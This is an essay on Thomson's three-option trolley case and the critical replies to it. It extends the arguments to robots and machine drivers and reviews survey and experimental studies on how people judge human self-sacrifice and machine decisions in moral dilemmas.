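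## The trolley case in which the decision-maker can die instead

In the trolley cases described so far, the person at the switch is safe. In a 2008 article, "Turning the Trolley", Thomson put the bystander in danger too, and used the new case to argue that she had been wrong to say he may turn the trolley in the two-option case. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) describes how Thomson's graduate student Alex Friedman examined philosophers' explanations of why a bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the large man off the footbridge. Friedman concluded that none of the explanations worked, because the bystander may not turn the trolley either, and Thomson came to agree.

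### Thomson's argument

In the three-option case, the bystander can throw the switch to the right, and the trolley will kill one workman. He can throw it to the left, and the trolley will kill him, because he is standing on the left-hand track. Or he can do nothing, and it will kill five. Thomson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The bystander must not kill the workman to save the five if he can save them by killing himself.
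2. Morality does not require him to give up his life for five strangers, so he may decline to.
3. If he declines, he must let the five die.
4. In the two-option case he cannot turn the trolley onto himself, but he still may not make the workman pay a price that he would refuse to pay himself, or that the workman has not agreed to pay.
5. He must therefore let the five die in the two-option case as well.

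The first step relies on what Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, calls the Self-Cost Claim: someone who wants to do a good deed and can bear the loss it requires should not impose that loss on somebody else. A man who wants to buy a beggar lunch may not take the money from his neighbour's wallet when his own is full. It would be strange if leaving his own wallet at home made this permissible, and Thomson thinks the two-option case is similar.

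The second step is that sacrificing oneself here is supererogatory, meaning good to do but not morally required. The fourth step separates bystanders who would turn the trolley onto themselves from those who would not. Thomson expects that most people would not. She says such a person cannot decently regard himself as entitled to make the workman die for a good deed that he would not die for himself.

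A few people would turn the trolley onto themselves. Thomson argues that they may give up their own lives but may not turn the trolley onto the workman without his consent, since he may not be so generous and has no duty to be. She also doubts that such generosity is admirable. She can understand someone dying for his children or friends. But she imagines a man who offers a hospital all his vital organs as soon as he hears that five strangers need them, and says she would not be proud of her children if they valued their lives as little as he does.

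Thomson judges the driver of the trolley differently from the bystander. She compares him to a motorist whose brakes fail as he approaches five people. If the motorist takes his hands off the wheel, he runs them over, and he cannot claim that he only let them die. She concludes that the driver must steer onto the one workman, even if he would have refused to steer into a wall and die himself. If he can kill only himself instead, Thomson thinks he has a duty to do so. In her view, a driver who did nothing would treat the five unjustly, unlike a bystander who did nothing.

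This difference depends on Foot's view that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Thomson accepted that view in 2008 but admitted that she knew of no fully convincing explanation for it.

### Declining to die and turning the trolley anyway

Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, questions whether a conclusion about a choice among three options also holds when only two are available. Kamm gives an example in which it does not. Suppose a passer-by can stop a murder either by killing the murderer or by shooting him in the leg. Killing him would be wrong, because a leg wound would be enough to stop him. If the passer-by could only kill him or let the murder happen, killing him might be permissible.

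Thomson's defenders could answer that the passer-by ought to shoot the murderer in the leg, whereas the bystander may decline to die. The loss of an option that he was free to refuse should then make no difference. Kamm replies that an option can matter even if nobody takes it. Someone who has to choose between his own life and a stranger's might have to treat the two alike, although he would have no such duty if his own life were not at stake. (Kamm herself doubts that he has this duty. She thinks the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman even in the three-option case.)

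Thomson infers that the bystander who would refuse to die may not turn the trolley, because he cannot decently regard himself as entitled to turn it. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, thinks this does not follow. Shaver imagines a selfish man who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives. The man cannot decently regard himself as entitled to blacken someone else's toenail to save them, but if that is the only way to save them, Shaver holds that he not only may do it but must.

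In another of Shaver's examples, a president who dodged the draft as a young man is deciding whether to introduce one. Whether he should depends on whether the gain in military strength is worth the loss of liberty. His past does not change the answer, though perhaps it means he cannot decently think himself entitled to send others to fight.

Shaver accepts that people would think badly of a man who killed the workman after refusing to die himself, but argues that someone with a flawed character can still act rightly. If the man is too frightened to turn the trolley onto himself, letting five people die makes his conduct worse. Shaver ranks turning the trolley onto oneself above turning it onto the workman, and ranks doing nothing last. Someone who is permitted to decline the best option would normally be expected to choose the next best. The frightened man could also ask a braver stranger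 to take over the switch. If the stranger would have been willing to die, and the workman's lack of consent does not settle the matter, she is permitted to turn the trolley onto the workman, who would then die despite the frightened man's scruples.

Simkulet adds that many moral theories allow people to treat themselves differently from others. Most people think that someone may kill in self-defence even if the attacker is innocent, such as one acting on a misunderstanding. If people may protect their own lives in this way, the bystander's refusal to die does not by itself show that he must spare the workman.

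Kamm makes a similar distinction between volunteering and imposing. A citizen may support a military draft without having any duty to volunteer. A witness may give evidence that convicts a defendant even if neither of them would have to testify against himself. Kamm also thinks a passer-by may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else, even if he would not have done so if the trolley were going to bounce towards him. But he may not decently condemn the other person for failing to volunteer.

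These examples show that Thomson's general idea about good deeds is too broad, but some of them are very different from killing someone. Governments impose drafts by law, for example, and spread the risk across many people. The shield example is closest to the trolley case, but someone who agreed with Thomson about the switch might well think the shield wrong too.

### Treating the workman as an equal

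Thomson's argument is partly about fairness, since the bystander seems to count his own life for more than the workman's. In 2009 the philosopher William FitzPatrick proposed a weaker test of fairness, which Di Nucci quotes and criticises in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*. On FitzPatrick's test, the bystander respects the workman as an equal if he recognises that the workman, in his place, would have had the same right to turn the trolley onto him. The bystander does not have to be willing to turn it onto himself.

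Di Nucci calls this the law of the jungle, because it lets whoever happens to reach the switch first kill the other. He also thinks it leads to an absurdity. If the bystander recognises the workman's right to kill him, it seems he could not try to stop the workman.

Kamm's account offers a way to avoid the absurdity, because she thinks people may resist acts that others are permitted to do. If the workman had his own switch, he would be allowed to send the trolley back, even though the bystander had done nothing wrong. The same would be true if they changed places. The worry about luck remains, but a rule can be fair even if luck decides whom it harms. If six workers drew lots each morning for their places on the tracks, each would have a five in six chance of dying if nobody turned the trolley and a one in six chance if somebody did, so all of them would have reason to want a rule that allowed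 turning it. In his introduction to *The Trolley Problem*, Hallvard Lillehammer (2023) reports that FitzPatrick has since defended the bystander by appealing to reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public places.

### The workman's consent

If these replies succeed, Thomson has to rely on the workman's lack of consent. FitzPatrick thinks this begs the question, because people who approve of turning the trolley know that the workman has not agreed to it and think the bystander may turn it anyway. Shaver makes the same complaint and adds that relying on lack of consent makes the three-option case unnecessary. If the workman's lack of consent is enough to make turning the trolley wrong, it makes no difference what the bystander would have been willing to do.

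Simkulet gives a reason why consent might matter less here than on the footbridge. The large man can decide for himself whether to jump, so a person who pushes him takes that decision away. The workman on the side track has no such decision to make, because only the bystander can reach the switch. A critic could reply that the workman would still have an opinion if asked.

Di Nucci defends Thomson by relying instead on her remarks about altruism. In his view, dying for five strangers has no moral value, and people are free to give up their own lives this way but not anyone else's. The first claim is surprising, since people often admire someone who drowns while trying to save a stranger's children. It also does not obviously help Thomson. The bystander who turns the trolley onto the workman is trying to save five lives, and that has value even if his willingness to die for them does not.

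In the abstract of *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, Graham also calls Thomson's 2008 position illuminating but mistaken. According to Lillehammer, Graham has since defended the bystander who leaves the switch alone. The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that the bystander must turn the trolley, because people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or making an unreasonable sacrifice. Graham rejects this premise and argues that the bystander may do nothing.

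Kamm also challenges Thomson's view that the driver must kill one person if his only alternative is to kill five. Suppose the driver could stop the trolley only by pressing a button that tipped the large man off the footbridge. Most people would say he may not press it, even though he will otherwise kill five people. Kamm concludes that how the one person dies matters, as well as who kills him, and that if the driver may turn the trolley, the bystander may too.

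### Principle P

Thomson could object that Shaver's toenail example differs from the trolley because everyone has a duty to give up a toenail for five lives, but nobody has a duty to give up his own life for them. Shaver considers a principle, which he calls P, that makes use of this difference:

- I may make the one person bear a cost if I would have been required to bear it myself.
- I may not make him bear it if my bearing it would have been supererogatory.

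P permits the selfish man to blacken a stranger's toenail and forbids the bystander to kill the workman. A cowardly bystander and a heroic one would have the same permissions under P, because those permissions depend on what they would have been morally required to do, not on what they would actually have done.

Shaver has two doubts about P. First, people are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than that P is true, so the trolley case may be a reason to reject P. Second, if the bystander may refuse to die because morality lets people give their own interests extra weight, this permission does not explain why he must protect the workman, whose interests are not his own.

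### Two experiments

Di Nucci's *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* describes an online survey in which Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser (2011) asked people about the three-option case. In one version, a man called Jesse had his foot stuck in one of the side tracks. 43% of participants said he should turn the trolley onto the other person, 38% said he should turn it onto himself, and 18.7% said he should do nothing. In another version, participants imagined that they were at the switch themselves, and 48% said they should turn the trolley onto the other person, 33.7% chose themselves, and 18.2% would do nothing.

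Thomson allows the bystander in the three-option case either to do nothing or to sacrifice himself, and 51.9% of the participants who imagined themselves at the switch chose one of these. Huebner and Hauser thought their results counted against her because so few people did nothing. The 48% who chose to sacrifice someone else are a bigger problem for her view, because she finds that choice so plainly unacceptable that she asks how the bystander could "dare" to make it.

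Di Nucci objected that Huebner and Hauser had asked the wrong question. Thomson wanted to change people's minds about the two-option case, so he thought researchers should ask about it after people had considered the case with self-sacrifice. He did this in an online survey of 152 people in December 2011. One group answered the self-sacrifice case first and then the two-option case, and another answered them in the opposite order. The last group began with a case that had a different stranger on each side track, which gave them three options but no way to sacrifice themselves.

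| What participants answered before the two-option case | Participants | Would turn the trolley in the two-option case |
|---|---|---|
| The three-option case with self-sacrifice | 75 | 38.7% |
| Nothing | 45 | 66.7% |
| A three-way case without self-sacrifice | 32 | 56.3% |

Di Nucci calls the results overwhelming and says they are what Thomson predicted. The gap between 38.7% and 66.7% is statistically significant, but it could be the effect of answering any three-way case first. The last group was included to test for this, and the comparison with that group (29 of 75 people against 18 of 32) isolates the effect of self-sacrifice. In a footnote, Di Nucci reports a chi-square of 2.82 for this comparison and admits that it is not significant, which he says weakens his claim.

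That value corresponds to a p of about 0.09. If the option to die instead made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 9 out of 100 studies of this size. The observed gap is 17.6 percentage points, but the groups are so small that a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 38 points, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

The first group's answers to the self-sacrifice case are also odd. Half of those who answered it (37 of 74) would do nothing, compared with only 18.2% in Huebner and Hauser's study, whose wording Di Nucci had copied. Another 26 would turn the trolley onto the other person and 11 onto themselves. When the same group reached the two-option case, 29 would turn the trolley, close to the 26 who had chosen to kill the other person in the first case. Many participants may have repeated their first answer, but Di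 Nucci gives only the totals, so it is unclear how many did.

If a larger study confirmed the effect, it could mean that people had noticed a good reason not to kill the workman, or only that they had just imagined themselves in his place. Di Nucci mentions both explanations. He also asked what people should do, and someone may think turning the trolley is permissible without thinking they should do it.

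### A robot on the left-hand track

Thomson, Shaver and Kamm wrote about human bystanders. The conclusions that follow about machines extend their arguments, and are not their own.

Suppose the maintenance robot is standing on the left-hand track when the trolley appears. It can turn the trolley onto the workman, turn it onto itself, or let the five die. It has no self-concern and no backup copy of itself, nobody's safety depends on it, and the railway has a spare robot. Suppose also that the maintenance robot is capable enough to count as a moral agent, since otherwise it could not have any duties.

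The second step of Thomson's argument seems to fail for this robot. A human may decline to die because he would lose so much, but the robot would lose nothing it values. Kamm thinks it would presumably be wrong for a bystander to refuse to throw five drowning people a spare life preserver. The robot's body is like that life preserver, although losing it would be expensive for the railway. Frowe's principle gives the same result, because the robot would violate nobody's rights and make no unreasonable sacrifice. Even someone who shares Graham's doubts about that principle could agree that an agent should save five lives when it can do so without losing anything it values or harming anyone.

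Someone who does not value his life may still lose something by dying. Suppose Kant's unhappy man, who longs for death, is standing on the left-hand track. Few people would say he had a duty to die because he would not mind. His life may still be good for him, and he may come to want it again. If the robot could enjoy things, its future might also be good for it even if it did not want one. The case for a duty to sacrifice itself is strongest if the robot neither values its survival nor could benefit from it.

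A Kantian might deny the duty even then. Mahon reads Kant as holding that nobody may sacrifice a rational being, including himself, to preserve others. On this reading, a robot that could bind itself by its own reason would be forbidden to turn the trolley onto itself, and so would a human. This is a minority view about self-sacrifice.

If the robot has a duty to turn the trolley onto itself, it must not kill the workman in the three-option case because, as with shooting the murderer in the leg, there is a much less harmful way to save the five. That reason disappears once the left-hand track is closed. The robot also has a duty to save the five in the three-option case, so we can't argue that it may let them die in the two-option case because it was free to do so when it had three options. The inference from three options to two is therefore even weaker for the robot than for a human.

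### What the robot's willingness to die shows

In the two-option case, Thomson asks whether the bystander would have given his own life to save the five. The robot would have, so her objection to people who would refuse does not apply to it. But we cannot tell from its willingness whether it takes the workman's death seriously. A man who hates chocolate will readily give away his own Easter egg, but this doesn't entitle him to give away his sister's. A human who would die for the five at least knows from his own case what the workman would lose. The robot may know this too, but its willingness to be crushed is not evidence that it does.

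The robot can pass FitzPatrick's test just as easily. It can sincerely agree that the workman would have had the right to turn the trolley onto it, because it would not mind if he did. A fairer test would be whether the robot would give up something that matters to it as much as the workman's life matters to him. The viaduct robot might face such a test if it could save five strangers only by letting the viaduct collapse. If nothing matters to the robot that much, no choice about its own losses could show how much weight it gives to the workman's loss.

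The remaining objection is that the workman has not agreed to die and has no duty to agree, whoever is at the switch. He would have the same complaint against a robot as against a human, and the same replies would apply. When the robot is at the switch, Thomson's case against turning the trolley therefore rests on the appeal to consent, which is the part of her argument that most clearly begs the question, and on Foot's view that killing is worse than letting die. Thomson's worry that altruists value their lives too little does not support her case here, because the robot is not at fault for placing little value on a life that is worth nothing to it.

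The argument from sharing risks also applies when the decision-maker is a robot instead of a human. The six workers who drew lots for their places would have the same reason to want a rule that allowed turning the trolley, even though the robot never drew a lot. They might trust a human colleague more, since he would have to live under the rule too, but their chances of dying would be the same.

### Principle P and an agent with nothing to lose

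P seems to give the robot a permission that no human has. Under P, an agent may make the one person bear a burden if the agent would have been required to bear it. The robot would have been required to let the trolley crush it, so P permits the robot to let the trolley crush the workman.

This can't be right, because the robot's indifference to its own destruction would then make it easier to justify killing someone who does care about his own survival. A railway could also avoid a moral restriction on its human staff by putting robots at the switches.

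The argument wrongly assumes that the robot and the workman would bear the same cost. Either could be run over, but only the workman would lose a life he valued. In Shaver's toenail example the two costs are alike, because the selfish man's toenail matters to him about as much as the stranger's matters to the stranger. If "the cost" means the loss of a valued life, the robot would never have been required to bear it, because it had no such life to lose. P then no longer permits the robot to kill the workman.

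P less clearly forbids the robot to kill the workman. P forbids this only if dying instead would have been supererogatory for the robot, but a robot that does not value its life would not be giving up a life it values. One solution is to imagine that the robot valued its life as much as the workman values his. Sacrificing it would then have been supererogatory, and P would forbid the robot to turn the trolley. The table is based on this version and on the assumptions that the machine with self-concern has no backup and that its survival matters morally as much as a person's.

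| Question | Human | Machine without self-concern | Machine with self-concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| With three options, must it turn the trolley onto itself? | No | Apparently yes | No |
| Does willingness to die show that it takes the workman's loss seriously? | To some extent | No | To some extent |
| With two options, which of Thomson's objections can apply? | Unwillingness to pay, or lack of consent | Lack of consent | Unwillingness to pay, or lack of consent |
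| Does P let it kill the workman if "the cost" means destruction? | No | Yes | No |
| Does P let it kill the workman if "the cost" means losing a valued life? | No | No | No |

A simpler repair would be to consider what the workman would have been required to give up. On this version, anyone may blacken a stranger's toenail to save five people, because the stranger ought to have offered it, but nobody may turn the trolley onto the workman, because he had no duty to offer his life. The robot would then face the same restriction as a human, whatever its attitude to its own survival. But this version is close to Thomson's point about consent, so FitzPatrick's objection also applies to it. Shaver's doubt remains too, since people may be more confident that someone at the switch may turn the trolley than that any version of P is true.

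### Machines in the driver's position

Many machines that could face such a choice would be driving. A control program that is steering the trolley when the brakes fail is in the position of Foot's driver, so it doesn't have a bystander's excuse. Thomson's verdict on the driver does not depend on what he would have been willing to sacrifice. If the program is an agent at all, it must steer onto the one workman when its only other option is to hit the five, whether or not it minds being destroyed.

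Self-concern makes no difference to Thomson's verdict on the driver in the three-option case either. She thinks even a human driver has a duty to kill himself if that lets him avoid killing anyone else. So a human driver who values his life and a machine driver that does not value its own must both choose the track on which only they will be destroyed. Thomson's argument gives a machine a duty that a human would not have only when the machine is a bystander.

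The robot at the switch may be neither a driver nor an ordinary bystander, because the railway put it there to keep the track safe. Kamm considers a bystander who has promised to save the five and can do so without losing much himself. If he let them die, he might be treating them unjustly, whereas a mere passer-by would not be. Kamm expects Thomson to say that the bystander still may not kill the workman, because killing is a more serious injustice than breaking a promise. But if a safety robot could turn the trolley onto itself and instead let the five die, it would break the railway's promise to them, and it would have no life of its own to weigh against theirs.

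## How people judge self-sacrifice by humans and hard choices by machines

Thomson expected most people to refuse to turn a trolley onto themselves, and thought that anyone who refused could not decently turn it onto somebody else. Psychologists have since put such choices to thousands of people, in stories about humans, cars and robots. People often blame machines and humans to different degrees for the same decision, possibly because they think only the human has a life to lose.

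### When the decision-maker could die

*The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2008 experiment in which Moore and colleagues gave people 24 dilemmas about killing one person to save a group. The decision-maker belonged to the group in some dilemmas and was safe in others. Moore and colleagues thought that moral intuitions often reflect evolution, so they predicted that people would approve of the killing more when it also saved the killer, and the results confirmed this.

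Selfishness seems to explain that, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations. Suppose a sailor can keep an overloaded lifeboat afloat only by throwing one passenger into the sea. If he refuses, everyone drowns, including him. His death would save nobody, so he has no chance to be a hero. As Sachdeva and colleagues point out, people who approve of throwing the passenger overboard may also be thinking of the sailor's loyalty to the others in the boat.

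Sachdeva and colleagues instead compared killing another person with dying in that person's place. In their first study, 122 students, most in India and the rest in the United States, imagined themselves in four stories modelled on the switch or footbridge trolley problems. They rated their approval of each act from 1 to 6.

| Type of case | Dying oneself | Killing someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.87 | 3.98 |
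| Footbridge | 3.78 | 3.31 |

Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that people prefer self-sacrifice in cases of direct harm. But approval of self-sacrifice was nearly the same in both types of case, while approval of killing someone else was 0.67 points lower in the footbridge cases. The preference for self-sacrifice may therefore reflect dislike of pushing a man off a bridge more than admiration for jumping. All four averages were also close to the middle of the scale, so the students did not strongly approve of any of these acts.

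In the switch case, the students approved of self-sacrifice about as much as killing someone else. Thomson thinks the bystander must not kill the workman if he could sacrifice himself instead. This result is weak evidence against her because each story offered only one way to save the group, so the bystander never had to justify killing the workman rather than himself.

The second study asked whether people approve of self-sacrifice because the decision-maker loses so much. If so, they should also approve of a mother who gives up her son to save several strangers, since she might suffer more than if she had died herself. The researchers gave 364 students in Iran and 58 in the United States seven stories in which the person who died was the decision-maker, a stranger or a close relative. On a scale from −3 to 3, average approval was 0.82 for sacrificing oneself, −0.14 for a stranger and −0.67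 for a relative. So a great personal loss is not enough to make people approve of a sacrifice. People may think that a person has the right to give up only their own life, or that a mother has a special duty to protect her son.

Sachdeva and colleagues report no difference between the Iranian and American students, but the F values they give for this comparison (9.05 and 4.16) would normally be statistically significant. Either the figures or the conclusion must be wrong.

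Their third study is the most useful for thinking about robots. They showed 186 people online a drawing of a footbridge case, either from the actor's viewpoint or from the outside. People who saw it from the actor's viewpoint preferred jumping (4.44) to pushing (3.47), while those who saw it from the outside had no clear preference. People judge a robot's self-sacrifice from the outside too. If they were unimpressed by a robot that let a trolley crush it, they might be just as unimpressed by a stranger who did the same, so their reaction might not be due to its being a robot.

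People can consistently think that someone may protect himself and that it would be better if he did not. Most would not blame a swimmer for staying on the beach while a stranger drowned in dangerous surf, but they would admire one who went in. Moore and colleagues measured how much more readily people accept killing when the decision-maker's own life is at stake, while Sachdeva and colleagues measured whether people would rather he sacrificed himself or killed someone else. Their results can therefore both be true.

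Esteem also depends on the circumstances of the sacrifice. Sachdeva and colleagues expect people to admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save five comrades, but not a healthy soldier who donates all his organs to save them. Thomson had the same reaction to the man who offered a hospital his vital organs. Who benefits also matters. In one study that Sachdeva and colleagues cite, Spanish participants approved more of dying to save other Spaniards than of dying to save Americans.

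### Cars that can sacrifice a passenger

A self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid some pedestrians gives up nothing it values, but its passenger may die. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published surveys about such cars in 2016. People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but themselves preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs (summarised in Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*).

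Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, call this cognitive dissonance and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish but everyone would do better if nobody were. It need not be hypocrisy, since someone can sincerely vote for a tax and still hope to pay little of it. Similarly, the six workers who drew lots for their places on the tracks would have reason to want a rule that allowed turning the trolley, but the one who drew the side track would still wish he hadn't.

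Bergmann and colleagues used a virtual-reality car to study what people would do at the wheel. Their final sample was 189 people in Germany, two-thirds of them men, with an average age of 24. The researchers told participants that they were alone in the car, which moved at a constant speed and could only change lanes. On a mountain road, two to seven people appeared in one lane and a chasm in the other. The driver had four seconds to choose, and the screen went black just before the crash.

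Drivers chose the chasm in 52% of cases to save two people, 57% to save three and 63% to save four. For groups of five, six or seven the figure was about 70%. Individuals differed a great deal:

- 39% of the drivers always sacrificed themselves.
- 20% never did.
- 17% did so only when the group was large enough.
- The remaining 24% followed no consistent pattern.

Bergmann and colleagues suggest that the drivers who switched may have counted their own lives for more than other people's by some fixed factor. Call this factor w, so that a driver sacrifices herself only if the number of people she would save is greater than w. A driver who hit groups of three but chose the chasm for four would have a w between 3 and 4. (They also mention another possibility, that an urge to save oneself competes with a more impartial calculation and loses once the group is large enough.)

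These results don't establish the researchers' inference that most of the drivers gave their own lives no extra weight. Only 39% always chose the chasm, and even those drivers might have valued their own lives at nearly two strangers', because the smallest group had two people. To find out, the researchers would have had to offer a choice between the driver's life and one other person's.

The drivers were in no danger, and Bergmann and colleagues concede that a simulation may not trigger the reactions people have when they could die. A driver who steers into a virtual chasm might brake on a real mountain road. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a different view from most of these drivers. According to Bergmann and colleagues, it said that expecting people to sacrifice themselves in such dilemmas would be incompatible with human dignity.

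Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, compared human drivers directly with self-driving cars. In their first experiment, 187 people judged a human driver and 173 judged a car. Each read about accidents in which the vehicle either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. They rated what happened on a scale from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable"). The experiment tested three hypotheses:

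1. If people simply favour humans, they should rate the human driver higher whatever he does.
2. If people hold machines to a stricter standard of saving the most lives, the gap between driver and car should depend on how many people die.
3. If people especially admire self-sacrifice, the driver's advantage should be greatest when he gives up his own life. The car in the same position sacrifices the passenger it was designed to protect.

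The results fitted the first hypothesis best. People rated an action higher when it spared more lives, and rated the human driver higher than the car whichever action he took. The first experiment gave some support to the other two hypotheses, but the effects were small and did not replicate in a second experiment. In that experiment, the researchers named one of the cars Alina and described it as if it had a mind. This brought the car's ratings closer to the human driver's, but they were still lower.

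The driver's concern for his own life may still have made people judge him more favorably, whichever way he steered. If he hit the pedestrians, people could excuse him because he was afraid to die, and if he hit the obstacle, they could admire him for overcoming that fear. They could not excuse or admire the car for those reasons. A fairer test needs a decision-maker who is in no danger, like the bystander in the two-option case.

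### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

In 2015 Malle and colleagues published two online experiments, with 316 participants in all, about a runaway train in a coal mine. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" could save four miners by sending the train down a side track, where it would kill one miner. They reported that people more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more if it did not.

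The first of those findings is less well supported than the second. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed the first experiment and found that 73.5% of participants thought the robot was permitted to switch the train, compared with 65.4% for the human, a difference that was not significant.

Later studies used similar stories and asked how much blame the decision-maker deserved. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more blame. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, instead of throwing a switch, the agent had to open a chute that would drop a worker to his death. The third experiment by Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, also used a chute.

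| Study | Human acts | Human does nothing | Machine acts | Machine does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, experiment 1, mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, experiment 3, no picture | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, experiment 1, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, experiment 2, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |
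| Zhang and colleagues, experiment 1, AI program | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, experiment 3, AI program | 47.7 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

In the first four rows, acting instead of doing nothing adds more blame for a human than for a robot. Researchers call this the human-robot asymmetry, and its form varies between rows. In the first row, people blamed the human more than the robot for acting (47.9 against 24.0) and blamed both almost equally for doing nothing. In the fourth row, they blamed both almost equally for acting, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3).

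Some of this may come from how the researchers treated participants who thought blaming a robot made no sense. Malle and Scheutz note that such people often set the blame scale to zero, and the averages above from their study seem to include these participants. Komatsu and colleagues removed them before analysing blame. Removing them raises the robot's average blame for both decisions, so the asymmetry can stay the same size while the gap between human and robot appears when they do nothing instead of when they act. It is therefore unclear whether people are lenient towards robots that act or towards humans who do nothing.

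Malle and Scheutz (2016) also varied the machine's appearance. In their first experiment, with 633 participants, people who saw a drawing of a mechanical robot blamed it 7.4 points more for doing nothing than for acting. When the same text came with a drawing of a humanoid robot, people blamed it 10.3 points less for doing nothing than for acting, similar to how they judged the human. The difference between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce the asymmetry.

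The asymmetry appeared again in the third experiment, with 423 participants, for the mechanical robot but not for the humanoid one. The evidence was still weak. For the version without pictures, the published p is 0.031, which appears to be one-sided; the two-sided value would be about 0.06. For the illustrated mechanical robot, p was 0.08. The asymmetry also depended on wording, disappearing in the first experiment when the story said that the robot directed the train "toward the single miner".

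Komatsu and colleagues had larger samples. Their first experiment analysed answers from 503 people in Japan, and their second compared 712 people in Japan with 422 in the United States. In the second, Japanese participants were more willing to let a robot open the chute (50.6%) than a human (39.7%), whereas Americans were about as willing to let the robot do it (54.8%) as the human (56.8%). People in both countries tended to blame the robot more than the human for doing nothing, though the effect was not significant among the Americans alone. But among people who thought opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it, the gap in blame was just under 17 points in both countries.

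Other work supports a modest effect. Scheutz and Malle have studied how people judge a robot that must decide whether to kill some people to save others. Komatsu and colleagues report that a series of their studies with more than 3,000 Americans found an average asymmetry of 0.25 standard deviations. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu did not find the same pattern of blame, but it differed from the American studies in several ways.

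Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found in their first experiment that 195 undergraduates blamed an AI program more than a railway worker, both for throwing the switch and for not throwing it. In their second, 194 undergraduates considered a footbridge dilemma and blamed the human and the AI program about equally. Blame for pushing was 52.3 for the human and 54.0 for the AI program, and blame for not pushing was 39.2 and 36.9. The third experiment used both dilemmas with 236 undergraduates and did not clearly reproduce the extra blame for the AI program at the switch. On average, the AI program got more blame than the human in the switch dilemma only for doing nothing, which is closer to what Komatsu and colleagues found, but that pattern was not significant.

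### Whether a robot's indifference explains the difference

In all of these switch and chute stories, the decision-maker is in no danger, so people cannot be excusing the repairman because he feared for his life or admiring him because he risked it. If self-concern explains how people judge him, it must do so less directly. For example, people might think that someone who values his own life understands what he is doing to the miner, and that a robot does not.

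In a 2007 survey, Gray, Gray and Wegner found that people sort mental capacities along two dimensions, experience (which includes fear, pain and joy) and agency (which includes memory, self-control and deliberation). People tend to hold a being more responsible for wrongdoing when they see more agency in it, and to think it can be wronged when they see more experience in it. A wish to survive seems closer to fear than to memory. If so, people could hold a robot responsible while thinking it had no such wish.

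Participants in Malle and Scheutz's third experiment rated robots very low on experience (1.61) and moderately on agency (3.55), but most were still willing to blame the robots. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, people also assigned some responsibility to machines that they thought were barely aware of what they were doing.

Komatsu and colleagues asked people in both countries similar questions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Japanese participants attributed more experience to robots than the Americans did (3.45 against 2.17). If people blamed robots for doing nothing because they thought robots felt no fear, the asymmetry should have been smaller in Japan. It was, if anything, larger (0.42 standard deviations against 0.24), though the difference between the countries was not significant. This is some evidence that robots' supposed lack of feeling does not explain the asymmetry, but it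 is not decisive. The two countries differ in many other ways, and someone can believe that a robot feels joy without believing that it wants to live.

In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 18.7% of Japanese participants and 25.1% of Americans rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement. Komatsu and colleagues report that participants who did so in earlier studies said that a robot has no moral compass, lacks moral emotions or conscious thought, or only follows programs that humans wrote. These reasons don't include a robot's indifference to its own destruction. People may have had that in mind without mentioning it, but it doesn't seem to have been their first thought.

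The footbridge results also count against the explanation. An AI program presumably has no more to lose in the footbridge dilemma than in the switch dilemma. If its indifference made people judge it more harshly, they should have done so in both dilemmas, but Zhang and colleagues found extra blame only in the switch dilemma.

### Calculation, design and sympathy

One rival explanation is that people expect machines to calculate. Malle and Scheutz suggest that the drawing of a mechanical robot may have made people think of something rational and little affected by guilt or worry about its reputation. A repairman who sends a train at a man does something most people could hardly bear to do, whereas a machine that does the same is only calculating correctly. This explains why people blamed the mechanical robot much less than the human for acting, but not why Zhang and colleagues found more blame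 for an AI program that saved the greater number. It also predicts that people will judge cars and human drivers most differently when the numbers at stake are most unequal, which Mayer and colleagues did not reliably find.

People may also judge a machine by what its makers built it for. A kettle that fails to boil water is a bad kettle, and people may see a safety robot that fails to save the miners as faulty in much the same way. Their "blame" would then be a complaint about a defective product. But the stories gave the repairman and the robot the same job, so this explanation works only if people think the robot is more strictly bound to do it. They might, since a repairman has a life outside work and the robot was made to do repairs. Researchers could test this by describing a human who had trained for years to make exactly this decision. If purpose explains the gap, people should blame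 him for failing to act nearly as much as they blame the robot.

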